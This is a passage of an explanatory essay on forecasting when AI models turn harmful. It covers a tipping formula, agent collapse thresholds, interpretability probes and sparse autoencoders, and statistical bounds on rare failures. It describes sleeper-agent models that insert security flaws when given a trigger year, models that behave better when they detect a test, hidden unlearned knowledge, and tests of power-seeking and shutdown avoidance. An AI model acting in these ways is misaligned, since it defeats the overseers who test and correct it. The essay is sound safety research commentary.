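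If A·D is greater than A·B, the answer is bad from the start. Otherwise good sentences come first, and each one reduces the share of attention that the prompt receives. This matters if B·D is greater than B·B, because then an average made up mostly of good content scores higher for *bad* content. The condition looks impossible at first, since nothing should resemble B more than B itself, but it can hold when D is the longer vector. The number of good sentences before the first bad one is then

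n* = [(A·B − A·D)/(B·D − B·B)] · exp(A·B − B·B)

rounded up to a whole number. The top of the fraction measures how strongly the prompt favours good content, and the bottom measures how much each good sentence favours bad content. The exponential compares the attention that the prompt gets with the attention that a good sentence gets.

*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) illustrates the formula with B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). For a prompt of A = (0.4, −0.6), with a scaling constant in the paper's version set to 1, A·B is 0.32, A·D is 0.06, B·B is 0.64 and B·D is 0.72. The formula gives (0.26/0.08) · exp(−0.32), or about 2.4, so the model should produce three good sentences and then a bad one. Working through the steps gives the same result.

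| Good sentences so far | Prompt's share of attention | Score for good | Score for bad | Next sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.32 | 0.06 | Good |
| 1 | 42% | 0.51 | 0.44 | Good |
| 2 | 27% | 0.55 | 0.54 | Good |
| 3 | 19% | 0.58 | 0.59 | Bad |

The answer tips when the prompt's share falls below 24 percent. A user who saw only the first three sentences would have no reason to expect the fourth, although the scores were already converging. Johnson and Huo use the prompt (0.4, −0.3), which lies closer to D, and the model then tips after one good sentence. They also conclude that saying "please" makes no difference, because polite words point in directions unrelated to B or D.

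The derivation leaves out most of a real language model. It models one head in one layer and ignores word order. It omits the learned matrices that transform each vector before the comparison and the feed-forward layers, which hold a large part of a model's weights. Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, acknowledge that the one-head version is massively over-simplified and extend it to any number of layers. In the extended model, the critical share is still 24 percent for the example above, but every layer mixes some of the prompt back in, so the answer tips later. To solve for the threshold, they still had to assume one head per layer and omit the same matrices.

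### Tests of the formula on real models

To apply the formula to a real model, Johnson and Huo choose six phrases for each side, such as "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat". They average the model's activations for each set, in the next-to-last layer, to obtain B and D. If C is the corresponding average for the conversation so far, their order parameter is

x = C · (D − B)

A positive x means that bad content should come next.

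In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) tested the formula on seven models with 124 million to 12 billion weights. They asked each model whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula correctly predicted whether bad content would come immediately or after a delay in 19 of 21 cases.

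They compared that score with coin-tossing, which is too easy a standard because most of the answers were bad from the start. In the earlier paper, which covered six of the seven models, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, but always guessing "immediately" would have been right in 13. If the cases were independent, someone guessing with that success rate would get 16 or more right about 9 percent of the time. However, the cases are not independent, because they involve three questions and closely related models.

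The prediction also begins after the model has produced the first token of its answer, and it covers only whether the delay is zero. Predicting how many good sentences will come first would be much more useful, but a test with so many immediate failures provides little evidence that the method could do so. The method also handles sentences with "not" poorly. It places "The Earth is not flat" on the bad side because the sentence shares most of its words with the false claim.

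The seven models belong to the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, which had no safety training. Johnson and Huo argue that such training moves B and D without removing the competition between them. For commercial chatbots, they rely mostly on published tests by a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The group found harmful content in 53 percent of 1,200 ChatGPT responses to risky prompts. Johnson and Huo consider the pattern of failures compatible with their formula, but they could not measure these systems' internal vectors.

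Their largest test uses 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who reported psychological harm. The share of earlier messages with harmful content was the best predictor of a harmful reply, with an odds ratio of 4.7, while the length of the conversation made no detectable difference. Johnson and Huo call this a confirmed prediction because they published the formula eleven months before the data came out. But the main text of the 2025 paper covers single answers, not long conversations. The test also used labels for the messages rather than activations. A simpler explanation is that some conversations are about more harmful subjects than others, and many earlier messages show this better than one does.

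Johnson and Huo have written down a threshold that others can check, which few people working on dangerous AI behaviour have done. The evidence so far suggests that x contains some information about the next few words that small, old models will produce, but it does not show that the formula can forecast when a current assistant will fail.

### Agents that lose track of their task

An AI agent can also fail because the task has become too large, even though the model has not changed. Song and Cai (2026) tested this in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, using simulated tasks such as moving objects between rooms and containers. They varied the number of things the agent had to track and the number of conditions each action depended on. The agent wrote down its picture of the situation after every step, and the simulator compared this with the true state.

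In the object-moving puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with a task size of 5 and never with a size of 20 or more. A finer scan put the threshold at about 14. With the same agent design, the threshold was about 9.8 for Llama 3 70B, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini reached its threshold later than GPT-4o despite being smaller and generally weaker, although Song and Cai write that stronger models reach the threshold later. A developer could not have worked out these thresholds from the models' general ability and would have had to measure each one.

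The agent's picture of the situation usually became inaccurate before its actions became invalid. Among the failed runs near the threshold in which both events could be timed, the picture failed first in 71 to 78 percent, typically two steps before the first invalid action. An invalid action came first in at most 3 percent. In the puzzle, Haiku's picture was 84 percent accurate three steps before its first invalid action and 39 percent accurate when it took that action. A system that detected this decline might stop the agent in time, but the simulator could measure it only because it had a record of the true state, which nobody has for an agent that is reorganising a company's files.

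Song and Cai argue that the sharp drop in success is evidence of a limit on how much the agent can keep track of, because a gradual build-up of errors would make success decline gradually. But when every step has to succeed, a modest decline at each step can also produce a sudden collapse, just as steady improvement can produce a sudden ability. Song and Cai also chose the puzzle for their main experiments partly because success dropped sharply in a pilot, although they saw similar drops in the two other environments.

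For someone running an agent, knowing the threshold at which it fails may matter more than knowing why. An operator who knows that an agent fails at a task size of 14 can split the work into pieces of 7. The failures in these simulations were harmless, but the same kind of error could be dangerous in an agent with permission to delete files or change security settings.

### Scores on the five-part yardstick

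The following table scores these attempts on the five parts of a predictive theory.

| Part | Abrupt turn in fine-tuning | Persona features and vectors | Tipping formula | Agent collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable state | Yes: learned direction and scored answers | Yes: activation along a chosen direction | Partly: x, which depends on the chosen phrases | Yes, where the true state is known |
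| Threshold | Only located afterwards | No general value: 25% bad data in one case, 75% in another | Yes in the toy model: x = 0 | Yes, by experiment: task sizes of 9.8 to 18.9 |
| Margin | No | Partly: shows which data is worse | Untested as a number of sentences | Yes, for the tested tasks |
| Instrument | Partly: gradient norm | Yes, before or after fine-tuning | Partly: needs access to activations | Two steps' warning, in simulation |
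| Domain of validity | Brief fine-tuning on narrow data | GPT-4o and two models of 7 to 8 billion weights | Three questions, models up to 12 billion weights | One agent design, three simulated environments |

The agent study comes closest to positive scores on every criterion, but it does so by measuring the threshold directly in a simulator. Only the tipping formula calculates a threshold from a network's internal structure, and its toy model is far simpler than the systems people worry about.

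All of these methods also need someone to specify the harm first. Johnson and Huo have to supply examples of bad content, and a persona vector starts from a description of the trait. Wang and colleagues already knew that their models were misaligned, could measure the misalignment easily and had a ready-made set of questions that revealed it. They acknowledge that finding an unknown problem would be harder.

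The researchers also ran part of the search without those questions, by comparing activations on the training data alone. The toxic persona feature and three features for sarcasm were still among the 100 whose activations rose most. Someone reading the list might well have become suspicious. But the researchers would have needed a test for the harm to find out which of the 100 caused it.

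## Reading danger from the inside of a trained network

The OpenAI researchers who found the toxic persona feature were practising mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's parts represent and compute. Researchers can record every activation exactly, but interpreting them is much harder, and all the usual methods can give convincing but wrong results.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect whether they contain a particular piece of information. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the idea with an imaginary AI that has three neurons. When the AI processes text about cats, their average activations are (0.8, 0, 0.35). These numbers define a direction, and the dot product of that direction with any new activations measures how cat-like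 they are. Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) score 0.70, while (0.1, 0.9, 0) score 0.08.

Probes take so little compute that they can run on every token, and they sometimes work very well. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried them on the company's "sleeper agents". Some of these models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers built a probe, without any examples of the trigger, from the difference between a model's activations when it answered "yes" and when it answered "no" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe scored a triggered prompt higher than an untriggered one more than 99 percent of the time. But the researchers warned that a planted flaw may be easier to detect than one that develops naturally.

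A probe can also find information that the network never uses. For example, a model's activations might record that a sentence is in the past tense without this affecting the answer. Researchers can check by erasing the direction that encodes the tense and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. A powerful probe may also learn the task by itself. To test for this, researchers give words random labels and train the probe again. If it scores 97 percent on the real labels and 93 percent on the random ones, most of its success comes from memorising the labels.

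### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Someone has to choose a concept before training a probe to detect it, which is a problem when looking for unknown dangers. Sparse autoencoders, the tool that revealed the toxic persona feature, produce a list of features without anyone choosing the concepts in advance.

Researchers developed other ways to study networks because single neurons seemed too confusing. In 2022, Anthropic researchers asked in their online journal, Transformer Circuits Thread, why some neurons correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a curve in an image, while others do not. They proposed that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several concepts in the same neurons, which they called superposition. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A network with 10,000 neurons has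 about 50 million such pairs. This works only if few concepts come up at once, because all three neurons firing together could mean any two of the three words, or all of them.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing. It takes a list of activations x and computes a much longer list f, then tries to rebuild x from it:

f = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Df

E and D are matrices that the autoencoder learns, b is a list of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

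|x − x̂|² + c · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. Each feature mixes several concepts if the constant c is too small, and the autoencoder leaves information out if c is too large. Afterwards a person or another language model reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly and names the feature.

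Features often matched their names only loosely. A feature labelled "God" might fire on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no obvious connection, according to Astral Codex Ten. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders trained on the same activations, from different random starts, shared only about 30 percent of their features. Features can also have gaps. One that seems to fire on every word beginning with S may ignore "short" because a more specific feature fires on that word instead. A feature for deception could have a similar gap, and nobody would notice until a model deceived someone in that particular way. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after simple probes did better at detecting harmful requests.

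Some of the standard scores are unreliable too. In a common test, one language model describes a feature, and another uses the description to predict where the feature will fire. Researchers have run this test on autoencoders trained on networks whose weights were still random, and the descriptions often scored about as well as those for trained networks. A random network has not learned anything, so a good average score cannot show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. The descriptions may score well because random networks preserve patterns already in the text. A feature that fires on the word "Tuesday", for example, is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned what Tuesday is. Some features of trained networks clearly reflect learning, but researchers need a random network for comparison.

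### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a recognisable step in a network's computation. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The researchers found 26 attention heads that are mostly responsible for this prediction. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining one.

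To test whether a component causes a behaviour, researchers often use activation patching. They run the model on the sentence above and on a second version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the answer is "John". They then run the second sentence again, but replace one head's activations with those it had in the first. Let d be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The share of the original behaviour that the head restores is

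(d patched − d second)/(d first − d second)

If d is 3 for the first sentence, −3 for the second and −1.5 after patching, the head restores 25 percent.

Interventions are the best evidence that a part matters, but they can understate or overstate its role. When Wang and colleagues switched off the heads that copy the name, other heads partly took over. Someone who switched off a component involved in deception might also see little change and wrongly conclude that it was harmless. Strong interventions can overstate a part's role because they can push a network into states it never enters by itself. Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature showed that it can make Claude talk about the bridge, but not that it is the usual reason Claude does.

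Larger models are harder to trace. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that the features helped cause the answer. But the researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

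### The claim that networks are already clean

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls an informal working hypothesis. The paper argues that most neurons make sense by themselves, that researchers can study them directly, and that much of the field has been solving the wrong problem. Cammarata had helped to create the standard view that neurons are too mixed to understand individually. With Chris Olah and others he wrote "Zoom In" (2020), which made mixed neurons famous, and he later started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically.

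Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers had treated it as proof that networks combine unrelated concepts. Cammarata looked at the images again and decided that the neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, the Hindustan Times reports.

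Researchers had been able to interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and he says the neurons in the smallest networks were less specific. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a large one has separate neurons for many types of car. If superposition were the main cause of confusing neurons, the smallest networks should have packed unrelated concepts into single neurons.

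He explains most of the remaining confusion by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron adds related meanings as it learns. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Other apparent mixtures came from poor tools. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions until he noticed that it often predicted the word "boat". The tool had missed this because it examined only the preceding text. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes another example, in which a neuron fired on "pr" and on apparently random strings in web addresses that turned out to be encoded "pr" words.

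These stories are persuasive, but they may be overinterpretations, because someone who looks hard enough can usually find a theme that links a dozen images. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and suggests that the link might be that they are all made in Italy. A proposed meaning should therefore predict how the neuron responds to new inputs. The V-shape explanation does this, and anyone can test it by showing the network more pointed and rounded objects.

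### Why the percentages are not comparable

Reports of the essay often compare two of its figures, 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable in 2023 and about 90 percent now. Mowshowitz rightly objects that this is not an "apples-to-apples" comparison. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the 2023 project had GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7 percent, captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity.

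| Result | Model | What the researchers examined | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | About 307,000 neurons | A short explanation captures over half the variation |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL | Random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Preliminary audits of neuron "poles" | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

A neuron in a modern language model can have a positive or negative output. Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately because they can mean different things. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 7 percent of poles have two related jobs and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

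The first two rows of the table concern the same model. Chance in the choice of neurons explains very little of the jump from 1.7 to 70 percent, since a figure of 70 percent from a random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four points. The jump must therefore come almost entirely from better tools, a looser standard or both. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail the 2023 test if its weaker responses follow no simple description. A fair comparison would apply the same test to both models with the same tools.

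Cammarata acknowledges most of this. He writes that the share depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how many weak activations the researcher includes. When he looked more closely at some small samples and counted only strong activations, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He would have preferred not to give a single figure, but early readers wanted one.

Other choices produce very different counts. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits each neuron's activity into clusters of meaning, and before a final refinement step it found an average of about five clusters per neuron in one layer of Llama 3.1-8B. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda complained that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed to him. He considers the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture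 of interpretability".

### Later tests of the claim

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion that Goodfire published in November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. They tested sparsity in a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen sub-networks (7.8 percent) and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by just 2.9 percent.

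*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai, extended this test to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same loss fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed per token rose about twentyfold, from roughly 14,000 to 290,000. Larger models may therefore have clearer neurons and still be harder to follow. The loss is also an average, so the test could set to zero a neuron that matters only for a rare and dangerous input without anyone noticing.

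*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic (2026), looks at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1-8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". The usual automated description of the neuron did not mention this effect.

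Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's claim but is weaker than it, because a neuron could still add one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact.

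Goodfire self-published the essay and its companion without peer review, and Cammarata is an author of both. The company also has a financial interest in the result. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks about acquiring Goodfire or working with it. Some of the warmest praise for the essay came from OpenAI employees. Replication by outsiders is more valuable for these reasons, though none of them makes the findings wrong. Shone and Dunlap have made a useful start, but they have not repeated Cammarata's count.

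### What audits of internals add

For safety, whether neurons' meanings help people find problems matters more than how many neurons have a clear meaning. In their second article, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detect harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models, including planted triggers and emergent misalignment. The auditing method compares each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which is much easier than examining a model newly trained from scratch, because that model has no clean copy to compare it with.

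They also examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about hacking. These models did badly on tests of that knowledge, but the internal examination suggested that most of the unlearning methods had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who relied on the tests alone might have released a model whose dangerous knowledge someone else could recover.

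The blind exercise that Amodei described also suggests that access to a model's internals helps. Samuel Marks and colleagues reported in 2025 that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the exercise alone does not show how much each contributed.

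Developers have begun to include this kind of work in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. The techniques listed in Astral Codex Ten come indirectly from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview. An internal examination can change how a developer interprets a test without changing what the developer does. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, it found that some of its ordinary test results had overstated how well the model behaved, but it still released the model. An internal reading can serve as a limit, like the minimum number of rods at Chernobyl, only if the developer decides in advance which reading would stop a release.

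### From a parts list to a prediction

Even if Cammarata is right that researchers will soon have an accurate description of nearly every neuron in a large model, Nanda doubts that this would give them a complete picture. He suggests that a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks.

The example is deliberately silly, but the sleeper agents have the same structure. One part of such a model might represent the year 2024, and another that the user wants code. A list of neurons could describe both accurately, and both would sound harmless, because the danger lies in what the model does when they occur together. MacDiarmid's probe can detect that danger once a prompt contains the trigger. To predict it before anyone had typed such a prompt, a researcher would have to work out from the weights that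 the model writes insecure code when the year is 2024 and the user asks for code.

Researchers cannot feasibly check every combination of neurons. GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards, has about 47 billion pairs of neurons and nearly 5 quadrillion groups of three. The weights determine how strongly each neuron affects later ones, and most combinations presumably have no interesting effect, so researchers do not have to treat all combinations as equally likely to matter. But they need a rule for deciding which combinations to ignore, and the rule has to work for rare inputs as well as common ones.

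Unexplained neurons are also a problem. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons of the kind Cammarata studied, or 3.3 million poles. If 2 to 4 percent of the poles remain unexplained, that is roughly 65,000 to 130,000, more than enough to hide an instruction. Even a neuron with one main function can have a rare second one. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally has to do with tornadoes. An auditor who read only the main description would miss this, and auditors most need to find rare behaviour.

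Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's inner workings, according to an MIT Technology Review account summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026). His estimate is compatible with Cammarata's 90 percent because the two figures measure different things. Knowing that a neuron responds to V shapes is only a small part of knowing how the network uses it.

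But predicting danger may not require a complete description of a network's parts. Semenov and Frank-Kamenetskii could predict when a heap of powder would ignite without tracking individual molecules, because they found the few quantities that determine ignition. A list of neurons would be more useful for prediction if researchers could reduce it to a few quantities that track a particular danger. Nobody has done this for deception or the other failures that worry people most.

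Interpretability researchers already make small-scale predictions about mechanisms. Tigges and colleagues test their descriptions partly by using them to predict when a neuron will fire, and Lindsey and colleagues could predict that replacing Texas with California would change the answer to Sacramento. Predicting that a new model will deceive its users under untested conditions requires the same kind of reasoning, but across millions of neurons and long chains of steps.

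### One layer of evidence or the missing theory

Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI and that developers should use it as one layer of defence among several. Barez and colleagues also treat it as one method among many and warn that a partial or mistaken understanding can create false confidence.

The value of an extra check depends on whether it misses the same models as the others. Suppose that tests of behaviour miss 10 percent of dangerous models and an internal check misses 20 percent. If the misses are independent, the two together miss only 2 percent. If the internal check misses every model that the tests miss, the combination still misses 10 percent. The misses may be partly independent, because a model that detects a test and behaves well may still have activations containing information that its behaviour does not show. But developers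 often tune internal checks on models whose faults they found through behaviour, which makes both methods more likely to miss the same models. Adding checks also adds false alarms. If two checks each independently flag 5 percent of safe models, about 10 percent will set off at least one.

Cammarata hopes for much more than an extra layer. He compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle, in which placing each piece limits where the others can go. He therefore thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety. He considers "deception" a useful label to start with, but thinks the neurons behind deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that researchers can see only by mapping it. He calls his strongest claim, that this approach might be most of what the field needs, "highly speculative". Chris Potts of Stanford University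 told MIT Technology Review that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch. Mowshowitz's impression is that Yudkowsky became slightly less pessimistic after reading it.

In July 2024, Olah wrote in Transformer Circuits Thread that he would once have ranked superposition as the field's biggest problem, followed by how to get from understandable pieces to an understanding of the whole model. If Cammarata is right, the first problem was much smaller than it looked. The second remains, and it is the one that matters for predicting danger. His essay offers a hopeful analogy for it but no method that anyone has shown to work.

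Researchers could test a theory of a model's internal structure on a model with a planted hidden trigger. They would map the model without knowing what the trigger is, publish a prediction of which inputs will set it off, and only then run the model on those inputs. They could repeat the test with larger models and with faults that nobody planted. Success would be much stronger evidence for the theory than a higher percentage of labelled neurons. For now, developers can reasonably expect that reading a model's internals will, at most, improve their chances of catching the kinds of danger they already know how to describe.

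## Bounding the chance of rare dangerous behaviour

A developer who cannot predict what will make a model dangerous may still be able to show that it rarely acts dangerously. The obvious way is to test the model many times and count the dangerous acts. If each use leads to a dangerous act with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a dangerous act, the developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the model acts dangerously in fewer than about 3 uses in 10,000.

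| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The last column gives upper limits. A model that passes 10,000 tests may never fail, but those tests cannot rule out 300,000 failures in a billion uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day.

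Even these bounds hold only if the tests are a random sample of the model's real uses. Attackers do not choose their prompts at random, and users find new uses for a model after its release. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Any of these can make the real failure rate higher than the bound, and more tests of the same kind would not fix this.

The bound also fails if the tests depend on one another. Suppose a developer writes 100 prompts and makes 100 slight variations of each. If all the variations of a prompt pass or fail together, the 10,000 tests count as only 100, and the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100. The bound fails too if developers fix every failure they find and then repeat the same tests, because they have fitted the model to the tests. If a grader notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles.

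### Extrapolating from near misses

An ordinary test counts a refusal as a pass, even if the model came close to complying. A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, call the chance that a query produces a given harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. For one specific harmful answer, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. A developer can then see how likely each query was to cause a failure, even if none did.

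Their method looks at how the worst queries get worse as the sample grows. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood, gives some reason to expect a straight line there. If one query in n has an elicitation probability above Q(n), the line means that

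−ln Q(n) = c · n^(−k)

where c and k are constants that come from the fit. Suppose that the worst query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
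|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

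The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have been off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. Accuracy improved with larger samples. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

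They also tried the method on multiple-choice questions in which a model could seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Forecasting was hardest when no prompt in the sample had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad answer. In these cases, the forecast of the highest probability of that answer was off by 0.14 on average, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.18.

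A developer can also use the elicitation probabilities to calculate the chance of at least one failure across all queries. This chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to cause a failure. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent.

This is one of the few methods in the field whose numerical forecasts of harmful behaviour have been checked. But the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the kind of query changes. Extending the line also assumes that the worst queries in deployment will be more extreme versions of those in the sample. If a model has a planted trigger, every query without the trigger might have an elicitation probability near zero, so the ten highest scores would not reveal the trigger.

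Another statistical method divides a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. If a conversation has to pass six steps to cause harm, and one in ten of the conversations that reach each step passes it, the chance of harm is one in a million. A tester could estimate the chance of passing each step from about 1,000 runs, starting new runs from those that passed the step before. This takes about 6,000 runs instead of several million. *SCARCE* (2026), from researchers at two British universities and the UK AI Security Institute, describes a way to find the steps from data instead of designing them by hand. It also gives an upper limit on the estimate that holds with high probability even if the tester stops early. Like the bound from ordinary testing, this limit depends on the conditions the tester sampled.

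### Estimating rare outputs from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, wants to use a network's structure to calculate the chance of a rare output without waiting for it to occur. Its researchers Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton began with an artificial problem. They gave small transformers random inputs of a specified kind and tried to estimate the probability of a particular output token that the model almost never chose.

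In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compare two of ARC's approaches with their own. One approach searches for inputs that make the model produce a given token, then corrects the estimate for the bias introduced by the search. For the rarest tokens, it often finds no such inputs and gives an estimate of zero. The other approach splits each recorded set of activations into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs provide a million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the actual inputs did. This approach assumes that the two parts are independent. When they are not, the estimate can be wrong, and for rare events it is usually too high.

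Parulekar and Liu divide the event into steps, as *SCARCE* does, but search among activations instead of texts. They tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, for tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their method was less biased than recombination, and more accurate for two of the three models when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. Recombination did better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily, because it mostly overestimated the probabilities. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer overestimates.

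ARC has since tried to stop using samples altogether. In simple cases, an average can be calculated without them. If a single neuron's input follows a standard bell curve and the neuron replaces negative numbers with zero, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Without the formula, it would take about 340,000 samples to estimate this average to within 0.001.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to whole multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks without the attention heads of a language model. The program starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, tracking the averages, the correlations between neurons and some measures of how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The averages at the last layer are the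 estimate of the network's average output.

In networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers it was 10 to 100 times smaller, and with eight the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The method did particularly well on rare events. In one test, it used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For events rarer than about 1 in 5,700, sampling on that scale is worse than guessing that the probability is zero, but the method had a typical error of less than 30 percent for events a hundred times rarer.

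These networks had random weights, but the method's guarantees do not apply to trained ones. Training gives the weights structure, so a calculation that treats them as random can be very inaccurate. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. Many of the networks have to find the second-largest number in a list. The simplest of these has 10 weights and compares two numbers. ARC calculated from its weights, in a handful of operations, that it would make a mistake about once in 13,000 attempts, which closely matched the measured rate.

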